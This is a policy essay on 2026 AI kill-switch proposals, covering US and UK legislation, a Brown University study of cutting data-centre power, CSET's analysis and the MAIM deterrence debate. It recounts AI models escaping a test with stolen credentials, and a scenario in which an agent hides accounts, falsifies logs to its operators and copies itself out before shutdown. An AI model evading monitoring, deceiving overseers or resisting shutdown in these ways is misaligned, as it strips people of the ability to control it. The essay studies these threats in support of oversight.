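| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company carries out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours, with the order still in force |
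| Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| Company challenges the order in a federal appeals court | 60 days |
| Fine for most violations | Up to $2 million a day |
| Fine for violating the emergency provisions | Up to $20 million a day |

Somewhat oddly, companies would have to build the switch up to three months before the government published its advice on how to do so. The fines would also burden some companies far more than others. A company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long at $20 million a day. A company whose system brought in more than $7.3 billion a year would earn more each day than it paid in fines. The Attorney General could also ask a court to make it obey, but that takes time.

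Fifteen days is a long time to allow for reporting an incident if an AI may be copying itself, and OpenAI's own rule allows 30 minutes. The government's power would therefore probably matter most when a company refused to act or disputed that anything was wrong. In a fast emergency, the company itself would have to stop the system long before the Secretary heard about it.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It covers only incidents outside red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and "other structured testing", and this breach began inside a test. A government lawyer could argue that the models had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define other structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.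 The bill covers companies that make their systems available to others. OpenAI would qualify through its existing products, but it is unclear whether its duties would extend to a model that nobody outside the company could use. This matters because companies run their newest models internally before selling them.

The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident "has occurred". The bill suggests that companies prepare milder steps, such as slowing a system down, for when there is evidence of a credible risk, but it would not let the Secretary order them at that stage.

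### The other American proposals

Several similar proposals followed. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links the House bill with a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another from Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. Some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown, while others would only require companies to be able to carry one out.

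California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued executive order N-9-26 on 18 September, setting up an expert group to make recommendations by 16 November. Several leading AI companies are based in California, so the state could regulate them without waiting for Congress. But an executive order mostly directs the state's own agencies, and the legislature would probably have to act to impose a binding duty on companies.

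### Britain's refusal

In Britain the proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a power to halt a runaway AI before it could damage critical national infrastructure. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" and stressed that it was a last resort. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on another amendment. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down during an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. It was meant for dangers such as AI systems launching cyberattacks on their own, according to Computer Weekly.

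On 11 September the UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays the BBC, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if people could still use it, or develop one like it, elsewhere.

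This is a good argument against blocking access to a foreign model, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and a British order could not make them switch one off. It is a weaker argument against Sobel's amendment. If a rogue AI were running in a data centre in Slough, Britain would be best placed to stop it, and an American law would be of little help. The government's reasoning would also excuse almost any country from preparing, since most of the world's computers are outside its borders.

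The refusal was not quite final. Three days earlier, the government had declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI but had left room for narrower measures (Figueiredo (2026)). On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a Commons committee chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)).

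The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It listed ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and weak control over what companies do with models before release, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which people could always tell when AI was going wrong "and step in". His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also promised to pass the cyber bill, which will bring data centres under security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, compared with 15 days in the American bill. The announcement did not include a power to shut data centres down, and Britain has not yet said who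 in the country could step in, or how.

### The Brown University study

The most detailed study of whether a government could cut the power came out on 28 October, three months after the House bill. Its lead author, Jeff Colgan, is a political scientist who directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. He and his colleagues ranked the possible American responses to a rogue AI from most precise to bluntest. The last column below compares their ranking with the House bill and Sobel's amendment.

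| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | Covered by a 2026 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | House bill, but only through incident reports |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that nobody knows about | House bill, for accounts on the company's own service |
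| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | House bill |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Sobel's amendment, in the UK |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed path is enough | No |
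| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has computers abroad | No |

Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble with the first two steps. AI agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and they have obtained and used accounts their operators did not know about.

The case for cutting the power rests on a scenario closer to a serious crime than to a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a civilisational emergency. In the scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading company's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers lease space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new accounts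 for itself under the firm's billing arrangements and extracts payments that look like consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot intervene because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines.

The House bill seems unable to handle this difficult scenario. The medium-sized firm would probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. The developer might be above it but would have no means of obeying an order to shut down the agent. The data centre's owner supplies only the building and the electricity, so the bill would not cover it either. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. That is slightly unfair to the House bill, which requires companies to build a means of stopping their own systems,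 but it is accurate for everything from the fourth step up.

Officials would cut power through the grid only after earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer refuses to act, it is unable to act, the AI has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. An AI could cause all four at once by deceiving or threatening the people responsible for stopping it, which Colgan and colleagues call "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". This is a good reason not to treat the failures as independent and multiply their probabilities. If each had a one in ten chance, that method would predict all four together in only one of every 10,000 emergencies.

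### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

The study found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a data centre fast enough. Five problems could undermine an order to do so, including the difficulty of finding where the AI is running, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about the law and about which institution is responsible.

Finding where a rogue AI is running may be hard, because a few chips are enough to run a model. The places it could be are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant sites where companies develop leading models. A government that had listed every large training centre could still miss a few racks in a rented room.

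Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A utility can cut customers off to protect the grid, but here the grid would be working normally. Officials could go to court, and Colgan and colleagues consider this the realistic route if companies will not act voluntarily, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

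The wait may be shorter than that suggests, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. Officials would still have to identify the right company, find a legal basis for the order and persuade a judge that a computer program was dangerous enough to justify it. Doing all that for the first time in an emergency would probably be slow, so a prepared draft order would help.

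Even a lawful and immediate power cut might not stop the AI. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Data centres have batteries that take over instantly and generators that start soon afterwards, because their customers pay for uninterrupted service. Large sites also disconnect from the grid automatically when they detect a disturbance. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Utilities treat such events as a danger to the grid, which suddenly has far more power than it needs.

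Disconnecting a data centre from the grid doesn't switch it off if it has backup generators, and the US government has relied on this. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators so that residents could have more electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

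Suppose the generators have fuel for a day. At 10 gigabits a second, which is not unusual for a data centre, the AI could copy out a model of Barnett's one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes, and the failure of the grid supply might well warn it that someone was trying to stop it. Officials would therefore have to cut the network connections first or at the same time, and that is the step where a single missed path is enough. Somebody would also have to enter the site and turn off the generators. If the police can get in to do that, they can usually turn off the right machines as well, without cutting off the building's other tenants.

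This leaves a fairly narrow set of cases in which cutting grid power would be the best option. The AI would have to be dangerous enough to justify it, in a place officials had found, beyond its operator's control and unable to move quickly. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

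### Matching the switch to the incident

The CSET analysis, published two weeks after the Brown study, starts from the emergency shutdown systems that refineries and chemical plants have long used to halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Engineers at these plants know in advance what they need to stop, such as a pump or a valve. An AI incident could begin in many places, so Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches.

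A kill switch can act on the chips and buildings that run an AI, on its software, or on its network connections. At each level it can be narrow or broad. A hardware switch can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network switch can block one internet address or cut the links between many. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block his address, restrict his access or block the software he uses to run the model as an agent. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need several broad measures at once and more coordination.

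Before ordering a shutdown, someone would have to find the source of the incident, identify the least disruptive measure that would stop it, find out who controls that measure and how to reach them, and decide how to check that it worked. Most of this is paperwork that a government could do now, such as keeping an up-to-date list of data centre operators and their night-time phone numbers. But the agent in Colgan's scenario would try hardest to hide the source of the incident.

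Some kill switches would not require anyone to find the AI. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working when their licence lapses. Most switches require someone to act in an emergency, but an AI running on these chips would lose its computing power if no one renewed the licences. Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but designers would have to harden them against sophisticated attacks. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all of them. A rogue AI could still use existing chips until new ones replaced them.

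Software companies already sell narrower switches. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true for credentials the company knows about, but the Hugging Face models used stolen ones.

### Who should give the order

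In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that it is still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Public pressure for quick answers is strong. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

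The House bill lets one cabinet member order a shutdown, and most of the checks on that power come afterwards. A company can ask for reconsideration, but it has to obey in the meantime. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. Acting first and reviewing later is probably right in an emergency, since a court hearing before every shutdown would defeat the purpose. But a Secretary could use a vague definition of loss of control to punish a company that had fallen out with the president, and the company might be offline for weeks before a judge ruled. A narrower definition would reduce that risk. So would making orders expire after a few days unless a court renewed them, which the bill does not do.

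An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes a more sweeping objection, that the switch itself could bring on the disaster. There are at least two reasonable versions of this worry. First, if hospitals and power companies come to depend on an AI system, stopping it suddenly could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. The bill partly addresses this by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, and to consider making companies prepare to move users to a backup or an earlier version. Second, an attacker or the rogue AI might take over the switch and use it against systems that people need. The bill does not require companies to protect the switch against this, although the government's rules could.

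### The case for a modest switch

Supporters of the House bill can make their case without showing that a switch would stop the worst AI imaginable. Lieu calls it "imperative" that AI systems have one and that the government have "the clear authority and process" to use it, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Moran says that AI should keep advancing but that people must keep the ability to control what they build. Their case seems strongest for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which the AI started out on its developer's machines and the developer had every reason to stop it. If a company cannot reliably shut down its own model in those circumstances, it has little chance of stopping a more capable one that has escaped.

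The usual objection to a kill switch is that a clever model would resist it. Semafor reports that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable the switch. This is a serious problem for any switch that hasn't been tested on a model that resists, and a reason to test early, while models are still bad enough at resisting to get caught. Regulators could ask for something like Anthropic's test of its monitoring, which produced a number that a company can try to improve.

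The House bill would require a company to maintain the ability to shut its system down, but not to demonstrate it. The government would have to verify a shutdown only after the Secretary had ordered one and the company had confirmed that it complied. Unless the rules added drills, the first full test of the switch could come during a real emergency.

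## Why drastic proposals often go unexamined

Colgan and colleagues published their study three months after the House kill-switch bill, which is fast for a drastic proposal. The canal commission gave its verdict on nuclear excavation 13 years after Project Plowshare was approved. Nobody ran a climate model of sunlight reduction until 26 years after Budyko suggested putting sulphur in the stratosphere, and scientists did not ask what smoke from burning cities would do to the weather until 37 years after Hiroshima. Scholars of organisations and science have offered several explanations for such delays, some of which fit only one or two cases.

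### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had ever handled. Oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons spilled at sea, and regulators claimed that everyone could leave crowded Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" because their main use is to convince people that experts have the danger under control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book highlights the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which covered lines of command, replacements for dead managers and the available transport. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

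Organisations often write these plans by adapting their plans for familiar events. An electricity company that regularly deals with storms adapts its storm plan for a reactor accident, which is a very different event. This makes a disaster that nobody can predict look like a familiar risk, which people can then call acceptable. Clarke doesn't blame only managers, since regulators, courts, consultants, protest groups and the press also help shape the plans.

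If reassurance is the main reason drastic proposals go unexamined, we should find elaborate paperwork and no checks on whether the plans work. American civil defence fits this quite well. The journalist Ed Zuckerman quotes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) as claiming that preparations could save tens of millions of people in a nuclear war, while Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, said that no civil defence was effective. FEMA then did not change its shelter policy when the nuclear winter studies came out. The House bill could also produce fantasy documents, because it doesn't require drills. The other cases fit poorly, since Plowshare's backers were promoting harbours and Crutzen wrote about sulphur because he was alarmed.

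Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke is inconsistent about the harm these plans do. Clarke sometimes suggests that organisations write them and carry on as before, and sometimes that the plans make organisations less vigilant and weaken prevention. Guillén suspects the second, which is moral hazard inside the organisation that wrote the plan. Clarke also accepts that realistic planning has reduced the damage from some disasters, so a detailed plan is not necessarily a fantasy. Whether anybody has tested the plan's critical assumptions matters more than how detailed it is.

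### Measuring what is familiar

Atomic bombs burned much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet for more than half a century American war planners counted only the damage from blast. Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire*, traces this to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Airmen who aimed at particular buildings wanted to know what blast would do to those buildings, so the Air Force became very good at predicting blast and learned little about fire. Eden calls the cause an organisational frame, which she defines partly by "what counts as problems" for an organisation (quoted in Hughes). An organisation builds expertise in the problems it already works on, and the neglected ones get harder to take up. Eden concludes that the planners underestimated what each weapon would do, and that the government built far more warheads than its own plans needed.

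Zimmerman (2005), a physicist who reviewed the book, thought this was a conspiracy theory. He pointed out that Hans Bethe had compared the effects of small and very large nuclear weapons in *Scientific American* in 1950, and that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He attributed the gap to secrecy, pressure and inertia. But Eden's explanation doesn't require a conspiracy, only competent people working on the problems in front of them. She was partly trying to explain why no reliable method existed until the 1980s, although fire may simply have been harder to calculate. Even after methods existed, the Pentagon decided in 1992 not to rethink fire damage. Zimmerman's objection about the physics is stronger, because experts still disputed it. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) acknowledged that she had taken a side in that dispute because the physicists Theodore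 Postol and Harold Brode had persuaded her.

If this explanation is right, the missing analysis will lie just outside the sponsor's expertise, and an outsider will find it. The explanation fits more of the cases than any other. Livermore's scientists measured craters carefully, but Army engineers had to ask whether a crater would be clean enough for a canal, and a biologist worked out that fallout would reach villagers through lichen and caribou. Atmospheric chemists noticed the smoke that a nuclear war would produce. War planners had ignored fire, so they had no reason to estimate what would burn, which is the first step in estimating smoke. Reviewers also miss things outside their field, as when the Physical Society's experts on lasers and particle beams left out the software.

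For decades, climate scientists had the models and the knowledge to study geoengineering, but most of them chose not to.

### Answers that nobody wants to pay for

"Undone science" is research that campaigners or other civil society groups think worthwhile but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) argues that elites set the agenda for both public and private funding, so research tends to follow their interests. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them.

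Sponsors often paid for studies that could hurt them, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. The Atomic Energy Commission funded the biology at Cape Thompson, the Pentagon funded the National Research Council's review of nuclear winter, and foundations helped to pay for the physicists' study of missile defence. Frickel and colleagues call the influence of elites only a tendency. A desk study is cheap, and someone could usually pay for it once somebody had asked. Money matters much more when the evidence is expensive to gather. The canal commission never got its last two cratering tests, and scientists still have no good measurements of burning cities.

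They also describe "undoable" science. Campaigners in the Great Lakes region wanted industry to give up most uses of chlorine, while regulators insisted on judging each chemical separately. There were at least tens of thousands of chlorine compounds, so the campaigners argued that asking for more research on individual chemicals only protected a system that could never finish the job. Some questions about drastic options are similarly impractical to answer. Scientists might need decades to detect how reflecting sunlight had affected a single monsoon, so requiring that evidence before any decision would in effect reject the option.

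The anthropologist Steve Rayner studied how institutions set aside knowledge they already have. Institutions need a simple, consistent picture of the world to act, and they keep out facts that contradict it. His *Uncomfortable knowledge* lists four ways they do this: denial, dismissal, diversion (starting an activity that draws attention away) and displacement (managing a model or a target in place of the real problem). Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge* gives the example of American officials who began screening travellers from China for COVID-19 before any test existed. Probably few of the screeners thought it would work.

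Rayner's idea implies that someone inside the institution already knows the answer. The cases support this less than one might expect, perhaps because such people seldom publish. Weinberger's response to nuclear winter also doesn't quite match any of the four strategies. He accepted the basic finding and said it supported what the Pentagon was already doing, which may neutralise a fact more effectively than denying it.

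### Research that looks like endorsement

Some researchers avoid a subject because studying it might seem to approve of it. The sociologist Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work that they avoided as taboo or too contentious. Formal rules explained some of this, but more often the researchers had become wary after seeing a colleague attacked. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink moderately, but thought that much of the public would find the idea unacceptable. Other researchers avoided studying programmes that hand out clean needles.

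Geoengineering looks very similar. People quarrelled over whether to print Crutzen's essay at all, and research grew after a scientist of his standing had broken the taboo. The fear that studying geoengineering would make the public complacent seems exaggerated, because surveys and experiments on moral hazard mostly found no such effect. That fear also explains little outside geoengineering, since opponents of Plowshare and of missile defence wanted studies, and the proposals' backers didn't object to being taken seriously. Experts probably keep this kind of silence only in fields where most of them dislike the option.

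### Secret studies, missing clients and options nobody expects to use

There is good evidence that governments do analyse drastic options, but late or in secret. According to TIME's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, senior American officials spent their careers on a vast secret plan for the aftermath of a nuclear attack, which covered the survival of the government, the economy and the masterpieces of the National Gallery of Art. They began to talk about it when the Cold War ended. The Pentagon released its consultants' study of nuclear winter policy only under the Freedom of Information Act. When the US government dismissed the idea of using a nuclear device on the Gulf oil leak, outsiders couldn't tell how much analysis was behind the decision.

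So it is often safer to say that no outsider has checked an option than that nobody has studied it. But secret studies can be poor, partly because secrecy excludes the kind of people who noticed the problems with lichen and smoke. Eden describes the war planners as hidden and largely autonomous, and they left fire damage out of their analysis for decades.

The sceptic is also right that the studies usually came eventually, but the six cases are a biased sample. People remember them partly because somebody studied them, so they can't show how many proposals are never studied. The proposal to bomb hurricanes was nearly one of these, since the later calculations mostly appeared on web pages for the public.

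Some emergency options have no client to commission a study. No single department is responsible for dealing with a rogue AI, for example. One would expect studies of such options to be short and to come from volunteers, foundations or universities. Vermeer's paper fits this pattern. The Brown University study comes from a university, as expected, but is more detailed than the pattern suggests.

The last explanation is that experts don't study an option because they assume nobody would use it. This is hard to test, because people rarely write down why they ignored something. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi quotes Frank Fremont-Smith, who complained early in the Cold War that the country had almost no civil defence plans ready because the prospect of atomic war had paralysed people. But he was describing dread, which is different from disbelief. Eden looked for horror and moral repugnance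 among the military planners who ignored fire and found that neither mattered much, though she allowed that a study of senior officers might find more. If disbelief holds experts back, studies should appear soon after an option starts to look usable. The kill-switch analyses of autumn 2026 did follow the Hugging Face breach, but they also followed a bill in Congress, so their timing doesn't show whether disbelief or the lack of a client had held experts back.

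### A proposal that strategists examined at once

One recent proposal got a very different reception. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects, so a state that raced for an AI powerful enough to dominate the others would have to expect its rivals to disable the project first. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker expects to be destroyed in return.

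A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defending against these threats is impractical. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise it. They conclude that MAIM is "the default regime", and that states mainly need to recognise it and keep it stable.

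Three RAND strategists, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), replied within two weeks with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published on 13 March, and more replies followed in the spring and summer. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes MAIM as probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of conflict over superintelligence.

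Most of the critics found the same weak points. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The red line must be one that nobody can take the forbidden action without crossing, that the other side can monitor, and that both sides understand. The threatening state must be able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the prospect of harm must affect the target's decisions.

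The biggest problem is the red line, because AI takes over AI research gradually and a state can advance in small steps, none of which justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a rival who hopes to dominate the world, the threat has to include wider punishment, which is much more dangerous.

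Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are doubtful. They add that the threat of sabotage might itself be deterred. An American policy review in 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring is a problem for this kind of deterrence.

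Hendrycks, who supports the proposal, suggests a red line of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to the RAND strategists' charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive" by arguing that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. That seems a fair reply about who is to blame, but it doesn't help a state tell when its rival has crossed the line.

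Much of this speed came from using existing tools. MIRI drew on *Understanding Deterrence* for its conditions, and its author, Michael Mazarr, was one of the three RAND strategists who had replied in March. That September, Karl Mueller, another of the three, sorted the ways to avert attacks on AI projects into denial, punishment and reassurance in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors call these categories "familiar from deterrence theory". Hendrycks and colleagues had also written their proposal in the language of nuclear strategy, so the experts could start work immediately.

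The tools can't be the whole explanation, because they already existed in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban on advanced AI. The article was widely read, but it doesn't seem to have prompted comparable analysis by strategists. By 2025 the subject was more pressing, one of the proposers had run Google, and RAND had researchers whose job was to study it. A client for the analysis and a respectable author probably mattered about as much as the theory.

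The strategists were also quick to examine the parts of the proposal they already knew how to analyse, much as the Air Force had been with blast. They wrote a lot about red lines, credibility and escalation. Neither MIRI nor Wildeford and Delaney estimated how many weeks a given kind of sabotage would delay a large AI project, although the whole threat depends on it. An engineering estimate would need people who run data centres. MIRI's author cites war games in which sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either, and admits that this is a limited sample.

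### Studies that could teach the adversary

One respectable reason not to do a study, or at least not to publish it, is that an adversary may learn from it where the weak points are. Scientists have held back on similar grounds before, as in 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar in California called for a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering. The concern is greater when the adversary is an AI, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a public study of how to stop a rogue AI could end up in the next model's training data.

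Publishing a plan does more harm for some options than for others. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, so Hendrycks and colleagues lost little by openly listing methods of sabotage. They want each side's readiness to use those methods to be common knowledge. But a shutdown works better if the target hasn't prepared for it.

The argument for examining drastic plans is that unexamined plans fail too, and the people relying on them find out during the emergency. A capable adversary can also work out the general weaknesses without help. An AI would learn little from reading in Vermeer's paper that walls weaken an electromagnetic pulse or that the world has hundreds of undersea cables. Details such as which connections officials would cut first, or which attacks get past a company's monitoring, are more sensitive.

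A sensible compromise is to publish a study's critical assumptions and conclusions but restrict the details. The American Physical Society's 1987 report on missile defence was published in roughly this form, which worked partly because the physicists had resisted officials who wanted to cut far more. If no one is able to challenge the cuts, restricting the details can become a way to bury a study.

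Sensitive material also has to be restricted before it is published. The National Archives withdrew a 1958 Pentagon book of emergency plans for nuclear attack after a commercial publisher had reprinted it, and Secrecy News' *Furor Over Reclassification* noted that anyone could still buy a copy on Amazon. Even a restricted file may be exposed to AI if it is on a networked computer, since OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The most sensitive pages of a shutdown plan should probably be kept only on paper.

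## How the studies changed the debates

Nobody has to act on a study, even when it reaches the public intact. Among these six cases, one option disappeared after it was studied, another became respectable, and defenders of a third cited the findings to support it. Other pressures usually led in the same direction as the study, so it is easy to credit the study with a change that would have happened anyway.

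| Option | Who studied it, and when | Decisive finding | Outcome | What else was pushing the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digging harbours and canals with nuclear explosives | Biologists at Cape Thompson, 1959–62; the canal commission, 1964–70 | Fallout could reach villagers through caribou; nobody had shown that explosives could dig a canal | Dropped | Villagers' opposition, the 1963 test ban treaty, doubtful economics |
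| Winning or surviving a nuclear war | Crutzen and Birks, 1982; TTAPS, 1983; National Research Council, 1985; SCOPE, 1986 | Smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests far from the war | Supporters reinterpreted the findings | A view, already common, that nobody could win such a war |
| Missile defence with beam weapons | American Physical Society, 1983–87; Office of Technology Assessment, 1985 and 1988 | Lasers and particle beams fell short by factors of 100 to a million | Narrowed and redesigned | Officials' growing preference for interceptors, the Soviet collapse |
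| Solar geoengineering | Royal Society, 2009; National Research Council, 2015; National Academies, 2021 | It would probably cool the planet cheaply, but stopping could be dangerous and no body exists to govern it | Gained legitimacy as a research subject | Continued warming, Crutzen's reputation |
| Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and counter-AI | Vermeer, 2025 | None is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide | Too early to tell | AI models escaping from tests in 2026 |
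| Kill switches and cutting the power | Brown University and Georgetown's CSET, autumn 2026 | Officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough | Too early to tell | The Hugging Face breach |

### Four outcomes

Nuclear excavation is the only one of the six options that its sponsors clearly dropped, first for the Alaskan harbour and then for the canal.

Missile defence became narrower, but the physicists deserve little of the credit, because officials had begun to move from beams to interceptors before the report came out. A better documented redesign came after tritium got into the gas from the Gasbuggy test. Designers made a cleaner explosive for the Rio Blanco gas test, but it did not save the programme.

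A narrowed goal can be widened again, as happened in missile defence with Golden Dome, although the physics had not changed in a way that made the larger goal easy.

Committees that opposed using solar geoengineering gave it legitimacy, and public funding for research followed, as critics had feared. Nobody has shown whether research makes deployment more likely, so it is unclear whether this was a success or a failure.

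The Pentagon reinterpreted the nuclear winter findings, which Weinberger took as support for what his department was already doing. This was convenient but not illogical, because a finding that war would be even worse than people thought gives everyone a stronger reason to prevent it and leaves open whether more weapons or fewer would do that best. Findings about how an option works are harder to reinterpret as support for it. For example, a canal's backers could not have made much use of evidence that its walls would slide into the water.

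### What researchers have learned from environmental reports

Political scientists have asked a similar question about large environmental assessments. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, introduce several years of research into why some assessments changed what governments did while others had almost no effect. The team first expected the content of the reports to explain most of the difference, together with the links between the people who wrote them and the people who used them. After the first round of cases, they decided that potential users had to see an assessment as having three qualities:

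- It is credible, meaning that they trust the data and the reasoning.
- It is salient, meaning that it bears on a decision they have to make.
- It is legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and took account of the people concerned.

All three seemed to be necessary, and even together they did not guarantee influence. *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark 2001) opens with the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the UN Environment Programme unveiled in November 1995 for delegates to the biodiversity convention. More than 1,500 scientists took part, and the assessment ran to more than 1,000 pages. Governments had not asked for it, and by most accounts they made little use of it.

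Strengthening one of the three qualities can weaken another. Access to secret data made the missile defence physicists more credible, but it also led to the fight over classification, which delayed their report. By the time it came out, it was less salient to officials who now cared more about interceptors. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, discusses such trade-offs and the thresholds that a study has to reach on each quality.

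Different audiences also judge the same study differently. The Saami Council complained that nobody had consulted it about Harvard's balloon, and better physics would not have resolved that complaint. Weinberger doubted that the Soviet climate studies were independent. According to Clark and colleagues, international relations scholars would expect something like this, because governments suspect one another of using scientific information to gain an advantage. The UN's panel on nuclear war may face the same suspicion from the three nuclear powers that voted against creating it.

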